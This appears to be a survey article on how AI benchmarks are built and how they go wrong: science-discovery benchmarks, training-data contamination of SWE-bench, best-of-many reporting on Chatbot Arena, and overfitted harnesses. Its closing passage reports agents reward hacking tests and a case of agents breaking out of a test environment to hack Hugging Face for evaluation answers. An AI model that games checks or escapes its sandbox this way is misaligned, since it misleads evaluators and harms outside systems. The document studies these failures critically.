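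That assumes the noise shrinks along with the force. If the noise has a fixed size instead, it may hide the force in a distant measurement, since the force at r = 100 is about 27,000 times weaker than at r = 1. The system might then have no way to tell the laws apart within its budget, and marking it down for choosing the simpler one would be unfair.

A designer can check for this before release by listing the likely rival laws, fitting each to the data a sensible solver could collect, and finding where their predictions differ. The test items should come from those cases, and the range of possible experiments must be wide enough to show the difference.

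### DiscoverPhysics

For *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds of moving particles and kept 11 of them private. One has a force that decays exponentially, as in the example above. In another, attraction turns into repulsion and back at regular intervals. A third has ten invisible particles pulling on the visible ones.

The system is told only that the physics may differ from ours. In each of up to 16 rounds, it chooses the particles' positions, velocities and charges and when to measure them, and the simulator returns their paths with 5% noise. The system can also request that its current law be fitted to the data so far. At the end, it submits a short explanation and a Python program with up to five adjustable constants.

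To pass a world, a system needs both of these:

- The program's squared error on the paths of new particles must be below 10% of the variance of those paths.
- The explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 marks it against a rubric that people wrote. In the world with the exponential force, full marks require naming the suppression and putting its length scale between 1 and 4, where the true value is 2.

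The table shows five of the eleven models, all of which now have successors. The prediction error is relative to the variance.

| Model | Explanation score | Prediction error | Passed per attempt | Passed at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
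| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 predicted best but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. On the 11 public worlds, its programs met the prediction threshold in 35 of 55 runs, compared with 25 for Claude. Many of its good predictions must therefore have come with poor explanations. Its pass rate and explanations stopped improving after four rounds, while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then tune the constants.

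In a world where the force fades unusually slowly with distance, Qwen3.5 submitted 1/r² with a fitted constant. This law was wrong, but its error was tiny and it passed the prediction test, presumably because the test particles stayed where the two laws give nearly the same force. Qwen3.5's explanation scored 0.5.

In a world with an inverse-square force, four of five GPT-5.5 runs found the right law but failed on a test particle that passed straight through the source. The force is infinite at that point, so the particle's path depends on how the simulator smooths the force, which GPT-5.5 had no good way to determine. Designers should leave such paths out of the test or publish the smoothing rule.

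Choosing good experiments mattered a great deal. In the world where the force keeps changing sign, Claude noticed in one run that the velocities oscillated, measured over much longer times, and found the cycle. In another run, the same model guessed a constant 1/r force after the first round, then measured over shorter and shorter times, where the oscillation doesn't show, and grew confident in the wrong law.

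Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which the computer places the particles at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments than with random ones, but the open models did about equally well with either. This control is easy to add to any benchmark meant to test experimentation. If random experiments work just as well, the score mostly reflects how the system analyses data.

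Neither leading model solved the world with invisible particles, and no run proposed that such particles existed. Claude attributed the extra force to a stronger pull from the visible particles, and GPT-5.5 attributed it to a central trap that did not exist. In one run, Claude measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and put it down to noise and chaotic motion.

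*NewtonBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, was less likely to expose failures of this kind. It alters known laws, for instance by making gravity fall off as r^1.5 instead of r², and has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. According to Wiemann and colleagues, leading models solved about 30% of its complex tasks, and even slight noise halved their scores. But NewtonBench specifies the relevant quantities from the start, while in DiscoverPhysics identifying them is often the hardest part.

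### Variants of published laws

Particle worlds invented by a few physicists may have little in common with actual scientific research. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 118 research problems in six disciplines. Each problem has public data and at least one published formula, and comes in two forms.

In the "real" form, the system gets the actual data and looks for a formula that predicts held-back data better than the published ones. A score of 50 means the formula predicts as well as the best published one, and 100 means perfect prediction. Some splits hold back whole groups. In one task, for example, the system trains on the optical properties of 11 crystals and is tested on three others, where it may refit a few constants but must keep the same form of the formula. A model judge also runs the formula to check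 scientific requirements from the literature, such as never giving a negative quantity. A formula that contains a hidden lookup table or too many fitted constants gets zero for validity.

In the "parallel" form, the data come from a simulator with a new law:

1. Several AI agents each propose a structural change to a published formula, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance.
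2. Automatic checks discard variants that fit the real data badly or break scientific constraints, and a judge picks a simple, plausible one.
3. The researchers fit its constants to the real data.
4. They add noise sampled from the gaps between the formula and the data, after removing any local trend, and shrink it where it would drown the law.

The system starts with no data and can run up to ten batches of experiments. How well it predicts doesn't affect its score, which is 25 for finding the relevant variables or the trend, 50 for finding the published formula, 75 for also finding most of the added terms, and 100 for finding the whole hidden law.

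Here are five of the fourteen models:

| Model | Fit to real data | Scientific validity | Hidden law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

A model that submitted the published formula every time would score 50 in the last column without discovering anything, so DeepSeek's 49.8 is not by itself evidence of discovery. The share of complete recoveries is more informative, and it ranged from 0% for GPT-4o-mini to 42% for GPT-6.

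### The memorisation audit

Huang and colleagues tested whether models could recall formulas from memory by giving each one the names, units and typical ranges of a problem's variables, but no data, and asking for the standard formula. They counted a formula as memorised if at least three of five attempts had the same structure as the best published one.

All fourteen models recalled 11 of the formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%. To check the audit, the researchers ran ten OpenAI models on AI Feynman, an older benchmark built from textbook equations. Those models recalled 58.8% of its formulas, compared with 28.3% of the new benchmark's.

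Memorisation helped models recover the published formula but not the new law. In the parallel worlds, models recovered the published form in 92% of attempts when every model had memorised it and in 61% when no model had. The rate of complete recovery was 12% to 13% in both cases. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a solution absorbs light, all fourteen models found the familiar formula but missed the added structure.

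With the real data, models beat the published formula more often when no model had memorised it (36% of the time) than when all of them had (12%). Models may search less for a better formula when they remember the published one, or famous formulas may be famous because they are hard to improve on. The audit can't separate these explanations.

The audit covers only the published formulas. AI agents produced the hidden variants, and a judge preferred the simple and plausible ones, so a solver may be able to guess which terms such agents tend to add. Crowd workers left similar cues in SNLI. A designer can test whether guessing works by giving a model the published formula without any data, asking for the most likely modification, and scoring the guesses like any other submission.

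### When several laws fit

The proton data in Huang and colleagues' collection have the same problem as the force-law example. The task is to predict a ratio that describes the proton's electric charge from a quantity called Q². The training data stop at a Q² of 1.83, and the test data run from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried various formulas that fitted the training data about equally well, but their predictions at the far end of the test range ran from 0.09 to 1.02.

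The model submitted a formula that predicted 0.34 and scored 44, slightly below the best published formula but third among the fourteen models. Eight models scored zero, and seven of those had met every scientific requirement. The requirements ruled out absurd formulas but allowed many wrong ones.

A more accurate formula isn't reliably more valid either. When two models submitted formulas of different accuracy for the same problem, the more accurate one was also more valid in 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no relationship. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the most accurate formula for how gold absorbs neutrons, but that formula included a second peak that doesn't exist in the data.

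A benchmark can ask a system to list the rival laws that still fit the data and name an experiment that would distinguish them. This would show whether the system recognizes what the data leave unsettled, which a single formula can't show. Neither benchmark scores this, although DiscoverPhysics comes close by letting the system choose its experiments.

### Testing understanding through behaviour

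Asking for a formula or an explanation favours systems that write well. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing what a system can do with its knowledge. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds that a player explores freely, with no goal and unlimited resets. The player then takes one of three tests: filling in a hidden part of a scene from six options, spotting when one of the world's rules changes, or steering part of the grid into a target pattern.

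The same tests work for people and machines, and scoring them doesn't require a judge's interpretation. Five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than people on all three tests. The human score is generous, though, because twenty people tried each problem and the researchers used the 80th-percentile score, while each model had one attempt. On a pass-or-fail problem, this method gives humans full marks even if only about a quarter of them succeed.

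Judging by the records of play, one reason for the gap may be how people and models used resets. About an eighth of the different actions people tried were resets, and they tended to replay similar moves afterwards, as an experimenter would to check a result. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

Behavioural tests have a limit too, because a system may know how the world works and still plan badly. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text game about a haunted inn. An agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but then filled them so carelessly that a later guest had nowhere to go. Its score would look much like that of an agent that had never learned the rule.

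*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to measure how much of a task's difficulty lies in finding the rules. It consists of 70 games made from short strings of text, with hidden rules and goals. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games, but it won 69 when the researchers told it the rules without any strategies. So for this model, nearly all the difficulty lay in finding the rules. Any designer of a discovery benchmark can run this control, and if scores stay low with the rules supplied, the benchmark is mostly testing something other than discovery.

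### Agents that write the rules as programs

Scores on DiG-bench have risen quickly. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model tested on all of them. Where Battleday and colleagues could compare a model with and without a ready-made agent harness, such as Kimi Code, the harness did not improve results on the hardest games.

A more specialised harness did help. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, the agent writes the rules as a program, checks it by replaying past moves and plans with it, as in the team's earlier work on ARC-AGI-3. When the agent carries out a plan, the harness stops at the first surprise. These are GPT-6 Astra's wins on the 21 public games:

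| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

At medium effort, the agent also lost 34 lives instead of 96, so it was guessing less. At maximum effort, the basic harness had already won 19 games, which leaves little room to measure further benefit. The private games would be a better test.

Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of the harness mattered by removing them one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on ten difficult ARC-AGI-3 games. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with written notes lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the replay check lowered it to 62.3%. In one game without the check, the agent revised its program to suit the current level, and the share of past moves that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

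An agent that plans its moves by running its program also gives benchmark designers a record of the rule it is using. Anyone can run that program in situations that never came up in play. The program may still be wrong in those situations, because the replay check covers only what has already happened.

### Right answers from wrong rules

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with their stated rules on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that are each based on one simple concept. They asked models for the solution grid and the rule behind it, then judged whether the rule captured the intended concept, worked without capturing it, or was wrong.

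When the puzzles were given as text, some models matched people on the number of correct grids. But the best models' rules relied on surface features of the grids more often than people's did, so accuracy alone overstated the models' ability to abstract. With images, accuracy fell sharply and understated that ability, because many of the stated rules still captured the right concept but the models often failed to apply it.

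An unintended rule that fits every example isn't exactly a mistake, since nothing in the puzzle rules it out, and the fault may be the designer's. If the puzzle had a second test grid on which the unintended rule gave a different answer from the intended one, graders could check the model's answers instead of its explanation, which is much harder to mark.

Some systems, such as the orbit-predicting network of Vafa and colleagues from the first section, can't state a rule at all. They can still be tested by how they learn something new, so Vafa and colleagues trained their network a little further on forces. The task should have been simple for a network that already organised its knowledge around Newton's law, but theirs produced nonsensical laws instead.

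This is strong evidence that the network wasn't using Newton's law in any form it could easily apply to forces, but weaker evidence that it didn't represent the law at all, because brief training may not reveal everything a network represents. The probe needs a control, such as a network given the masses and positions directly and the same amount of extra training. If that network also failed to produce the law, the probe would be at fault.

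### Marking a stated rule

In most of these benchmarks a language model grades the explanations, so its errors become part of the score. Huang and colleagues checked their judge model against five experts, who labelled 135 submissions without seeing the judge's grades. On the five-level scale for the hidden law, the judge matched the experts' consensus 66.7% of the time and was within one level of it 98.5% of the time. The experts disagreed with one another about as much.

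Scoring errors of one level hardly affect an average over 118 problems, because some raise the score and others lower it. They matter more for the share of complete recoveries, which depends entirely on telling a score of 75 from a score of 100. Because the true law is known, software can refit the submitted formula's constants to noise-free output over the whole permitted range and check whether the result matches the law almost exactly. A limit on the number of constants would stop a flexible formula from imitating the law.

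Wiemann and colleagues used a single judge, from the same model family as Claude, one of the leading contestants. They note that it rated GPT-5.5's explanations above Claude's when the budget was two, four or eight rounds. This shows that the judge didn't always put Claude first, but it could still have added a little to every Claude score. With the full 16 rounds, the two models' scores differed by only 0.02, less than the statistical error. A second judge from another developer would help show whether the first one favors Claude.

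Partial credit can give trivial answers high scores. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to make decisions under a hidden rule that changes without notice, and separately to name the factors that matter. It scores the named factors by F1, which combines precision (the share of named factors that matter) with recall (the share of factors that matter that the agent named). Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.5% on this but only 8.1% on its decisions, where random choices would score zero. If four of eight possible factors mattered, an agent that named all eight would get an F1 of 67%. The score for naming every factor belongs next to the models' scores, just as an audit of a multiple-choice test reports the score for always choosing A.

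A system may explain the correct rule but use a different one. In five of the failed DiscoverPhysics runs, the main problem was that Claude Opus 4.7's program didn't do what its reasoning said. One program assumed that the source of the force was always at the same point, so it failed when the test moved the source. It helps to score the explanation and the program separately, as DiscoverPhysics does, and to report how often they disagree. A designer can also ask the system to predict a few new cases from its stated rule alone, then compare those predictions with what it actually does.

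### From toy worlds to science

Simulated worlds are much tidier than laboratories. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that theirs have few particles, a little random noise and no faulty instruments. Huang and colleagues take the noise in their parallel worlds from real data, but they first had to remove the local trends so that the simulator's average output would still follow the hidden law. Removing the trends also removes lasting errors, such as those from a badly calibrated sensor, that a scientist could mistake for a discovery.

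Practice may raise models' scores without making them better at research. Battleday and colleagues suspect that recent models do well on short games partly because developers have trained them in many simulated environments, so a new game often falls between ones they already know. Wiemann and colleagues note that models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one, which suggests that reinforcement learning could raise the scores, but they caution that the gains might not extend to science in general. They also cite a study of AI agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26%, even when they reached correct answers.

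Huang and colleagues' paired design presents each problem once with real data and once with a simulated law, which gives some direct evidence on whether success carries over between the two. Across the fourteen models, those that did better in one form also tended to do better in the other, with a correlation of 0.83. But within GPT-6's results, its performance on a problem in one form barely predicted its performance in the other (a correlation of 0.06). On the record of carbon dioxide in the air, GPT-5.5 beat the published formula with real data but found only the trend in the simulated version. On how glass-like materials bend light, it recovered the whole hidden law but did worse than the published formula on the real measurements. A low correlation is partly to be expected, because the real-data form scores prediction and the simulated form scores structure. Still, it suggests that these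 scores are better for comparing models than for predicting which scientific problems a model can solve.

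## How developers fit systems to a benchmark

A benchmark that is sound at release can stop measuring what it was designed to measure, because developers train, tune and choose their systems with its score in mind. Test items end up in training data. Teams try many versions of a system on the same items and keep the best one, or publish only their best result. They also build harnesses around the benchmark's format. Developers can do all this without intending to cheat, and much of it looks like ordinary engineering.

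### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination means that test items, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data or that the model can access them during the test. An auditor who has the training data can search it for matching text. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that popular test sets such as HellaSwag have turned up in text collections that many developers train on. Commercial developers rarely release their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in the models' output.

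The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a 2023 coding benchmark built from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of these problems for unclear reports and unfair tests, and in 2024 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers routinely quoted their models' scores on it at launch.

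In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that models had seen some of the problems and fixes in training. To test for this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's report, official fix and tests, and 15 turns to get details out of another model. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce a fix or the exact text of some problems. Gemini, given only the ID of a problem about usernames, produced the corrected rule and the line numbers where it belonged.

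OpenAI published examples but no count, so we can't tell how many points the exposure added. The examples also vary in strength. In one, Claude recalled a code comment word for word, but the fix deleted that comment, so an agent taking the test could have read it in the unfixed project.

The second reason is faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers on each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

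- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the report didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. In one case the original fix closed three bugs, and the report described one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These 138 problems were chosen for their difficulty, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362. But that rate still amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no system could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

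The two faults made each other worse, because a model can't deduce a name that the problem leaves out but can reproduce one it saw in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A designer could check for memorization by including a few items with an unguessable requirement and scoring them separately.

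The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which contamination could inflate its rivals' scores. That is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but the evidence includes contamination in OpenAI's own model.

### How much was the memory worth?

A model that remembers a fix might also be able to work it out. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models' success depends on recall by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, classes and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code within files and rewrote the code around each bug. The disguised program still had the same bug and otherwise behaved as before. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

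| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 300 problems with the strongest signs of exposure | 56.7 | 42.3 |

All four models kept about three-quarters or more of their score, but exposure was much more common than that suggests. When experts revealed the bug reports piece by piece, the models gave some detail they hadn't yet been shown on more than 65% of problems. Often this was only the name of an affected file, which a model might know from the project in general. On more than 18% of problems, the models gave part of the fix or the tests.

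Some of the drop may come from the new names being less informative rather than from memory. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the reports lowered them by at most 2. Even for someone who has never seen the project, `QuerySet` is a better clue to what database code does than `LedgerSuite`.

Chen and colleagues tested this objection on 110 problems that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. If the disguise had cut the score by about a quarter, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer problems, a difference small enough that chance could have masked it. The control makes memory a more likely explanation but doesn't settle how much of the drop on SWE-bench Verified it caused.

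### The successor needed repairs too

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Investigator agents supervised by researchers counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

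Engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks were broken mainly because their tests didn't cover the whole request, which made them too easy to pass. About another 25% had tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. If those tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing well, remembering the fix or finding it during the test.

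In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report changing or removing 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to repair it. 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the suspected faults. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a colleague who had seen neither the original instructions nor the official solution had to solve the task from the new text. The team used the new instructions only if that colleague's solution passed the hidden tests.

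Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remained. The repaired benchmark still separates weaker systems, but it can barely rank the strongest. The same systems score between 52.9% and 98.0% on a subset of 51 hard tasks.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

Repeated tuning can inflate a score even when no test data has leaked. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. An automatic tuning method produced nine harnesses and kept the one that scored best on 30 questions. That harness scored 84.4% on those questions, compared with 81.1% for the untuned harness, but on 45 new questions it scored 9.8 points lower than the untuned one. The usual sign of this problem is a gain that disappears on new questions, and the usual defence is a held-out set that the developer uses only once.

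As shash42 points out, a developer can train a model to behave as though the best prompt were always there, a technique called context distillation. Designers sometimes want to test models as they come, without any tuned prompt, but a model may already have been trained this way.

Selective reporting also distorts results, because readers don't see the attempts that scored worse. The main dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard with no fixed questions. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

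In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million head-to-head contests between models on Chatbot Arena. They found that developers could test unreleased variants under disguised names and publish only the score of their chosen variant. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate vision leaderboard. Google tested 10 over the same three months, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

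Researchers entered two identical copies of one model on Arena's leaderboard to see how much scores vary by chance. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but developers can exploit this noise by keeping the best of many scores.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report inconsistent figures, about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. Arena estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, adds that the size of the simulated effect depends entirely on how much spread the researchers assumed.

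The note's simulation uses identical variants, but real ones differ. The table shows how far the best variant's score would typically exceed the average. The first column assumes only random error, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which reproduces Arena's figure. The second assumes that the variants also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 15 points, chosen for illustration.

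| Variants tested | Luck only | Luck and real differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 24 |
| 27 | 10 | 32 |
| 50 | 11 | 36 |

New votes would remove the whole gain in the first column but only about a tenth of the gain in the second. Nobody has published the real spread. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it was probably real.

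Arena considers the lasting part of the gain a benefit, since the leaderboard helps developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the claim is only that Arena's voters like the model, and if the developer releases the variant it tested. Gevers and colleagues report that it was unclear how the released version of Llama 4 differed from the best-scoring one. The gain is poor evidence of broader ability, because the developer chose the variant to suit these voters.

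Training on the leaderboard's data has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on training sets of equal size, varying how much of the data came from the Arena. Increasing that share from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

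Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every tested variant's score and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena says anyone may test as many as its capacity allows. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The label corrects for luck but not for the second column of the table. It also doesn't address the complaint Willison found most important, that the scores of withdrawn variants stay hidden. Publishing those scores would at least let readers see how many attempts a top score took.

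### When held-out tasks share the shortcut

Developers have begun to automate harness tuning. A coding agent, which Zhu and colleagues call the Proposer, edits the harness around a fixed model, studies the scores and run records, and edits again. New tasks from the same distribution will expose stored answers, but not a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark.

OfficeQA's questions are about figures in US Treasury bulletins. More than half of them mention a scale such as millions, and in the bulletins, 95.2% of the statements that give a unit come directly before a table. A developer could write a harness that prompts the model to look just above each table for the unit. This would work on held-out questions about the same bulletins but fail on documents that put the unit elsewhere.

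Fitting a system to a benchmark's format can be legitimate. Zhu and colleagues accept a harness that writes "Answer: X" so that the scorer can read the reply, but not one that selects option C more often because right answers are often there. A harness may also rely on anything the system's eventual users can guarantee, such as the name of a field in a tool's output. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harness centered on a similar distinction between general and specific help.

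Nobody can list all of a benchmark's accidental regularities in advance, so the researchers' method, CHASE, sets a second agent to look for them. The Challenger may change the format but not the tasks:

1. The Proposer improves the harness using one group of tasks.
2. The Challenger suggests changes of format that might wipe out the improvement. Automatic checks reject any that alter the questions, answers, available information or scoring.
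3. The researchers try the most promising changes on a second group of tasks and pick one.
4. They test that change on a third group. If the harness loses enough of its gain, the change goes into an archive.
5. From then on, the Proposer must find harnesses that keep their gain, within a set tolerance, under every archived format.
6. The final harness takes one test on tasks that neither agent has used.

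The central measure is the lost gain:

lost gain = (tuned − initial, released format) − (tuned − initial, altered format)

Here "tuned" and "initial" are the two harnesses' scores. The comparison uses gains rather than scores because a new format may make the tasks harder for any harness. If both scores drop by five points, the lost gain is zero.

The coding experiment used the 51 hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 and kept 21 of them for the final test, with five runs on each of those 21. The altered format put tags around the bug report and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. HarnessEvolve is a rival tuning method that checks its edits on held-out tasks. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 105.

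| Harness | Released format | Altered format |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 59 (56.19%) | 60 (57.14%) |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 (64.76%) | 64 (60.95%) |
| CHASE | 71 (67.62%) | 71 (67.62%) |

HarnessEvolve beat the initial harness by 8.57 points in the released format and by 3.81 in the altered one, a drop of 4.76 points. CHASE's gain fell from 11.43 points to 10.48, a drop of 0.95.

That is a loss of five runs against a loss of one, on only 21 tasks. The uncertainty intervals for the score differences between the two methods include zero. The comparison also favours CHASE, because its harness had been selected to survive this format change, while HarnessEvolve had not been exposed to it. A fairer test would have used a third format that was new to both.

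The search shows how noisy results from such small groups are. On one group of ten tasks, the altered format increased an earlier harness's gain by 16 points. On another ten, it turned an 8-point gain into an 8-point deficit, and the change entered the archive because of that second result.

The clearest evidence comes from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks in which the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves and could remove them all. On 208 tasks, the scores were as follows, in per cent:

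| Harness | With shortcuts | Without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

HarnessEvolve scored highest with the shortcuts available, but CHASE led once they were removed, by a margin far too large to be chance. The table also shows a weakness in lost gain as a measure. The initial harness's score fell by almost 67 points without the shortcuts, so it relied on them heavily, yet a tuned harness that relied on them just as much would have a lost gain of zero. Reports of lost gain should therefore include the scores.

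Results on OfficeQA were mixed. In the first round, changing how search results presented the text turned a gain of 8.16 points into a deficit of 5.10. But on the 76 questions of the final test, HarnessEvolve's gain was slightly larger in the altered format than in the released one, at 2.6 points against 1.3. CHASE beat HarnessEvolve on a separate collection of documents, by 30.4% to 24.1%.

The study makes a good case that held-out tasks can miss a benchmark-wide shortcut, but a weaker case that CHASE reliably removes such shortcuts from real benchmarks. Its most useful idea is probably the one that takes the least work, which is to publish a few altered formats alongside the original. Scoring a system on one of them takes a single extra run of the test. Developers can tune to published formats too, so it would make sense to keep some private.

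### Which defences are worth the cost?

The simplest precaution is a canary string, a unique run of characters in the benchmark's files that lets developers filter those files out of training data. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers do the filtering and every copy of the benchmark keeps the string.

Fresh items protect better against memorization. Some coding benchmarks keep adding bug reports filed after the release of the models they test. Chen and colleagues note that such sets are limited in size and variety. With 110 problems and a score of 17%, the standard error is 3.6 points, so most differences between good models would be too small to distinguish from chance. Each set also stays fresh only until developers train their next models, and new problems may be harder or easier than earlier ones, which makes it difficult to compare scores over time.

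Anyone can generate as many variants as they want, as with the disguised projects. Like the edited items described earlier, the variants may be harder than the originals, and developers can train on them. Variants that keep the benchmark's format also retain the shortcuts that work across the whole benchmark.

Limiting submissions reduces what a developer can gain by choosing the best result. By the calculation used for the earlier table, the best of three variants is typically 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. But a limit works only when the organiser runs the test, because the organiser can't count attempts on a benchmark that developers have downloaded.

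Private test sets are the best way to prevent memorisation, as long as they stay private. But secrecy doesn't stop a developer from training on similar items, as seems to have happened with ARC-AGI-2, and private items in the usual format have the same shortcuts as public ones. Private test sets are also expensive, and OpenAI gives the example of its GDPval benchmark, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers.

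The biggest drawback of keeping test items secret is that outsiders can't check them. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, and Dan and colleagues could repair them, because those tasks were open. Open items also let outside researchers find the doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam. When items are secret, readers have to trust the organiser, and they have less reason to if the organiser also sells one of the models under test.

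An organiser can let independent auditors inspect the items in confidence, or publish a random sample. If 30 of 100 sampled items are faulty, the rate in the full set is probably between 20% and 40%. The sample has to resemble the rest, but ARC-AGI-3 deliberately makes its private games different from its public ones as a defence, so inspecting the public games reveals little about the private ones. Publishing each set of items after retiring it avoids this problem, but by then people have already relied on the scores.

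## When the tested agent takes the shortcut itself

Hiding test items from developers doesn't help if the agent can find the answers during the test. An agent that can run commands and search the web may look up a published solution, open an answer file left on its machine, or satisfy the checker without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen even when the benchmark's items contain no shortcut. Developers can encourage it unintentionally, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a check. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully so that models don't learn unintended ways to pass. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment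 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

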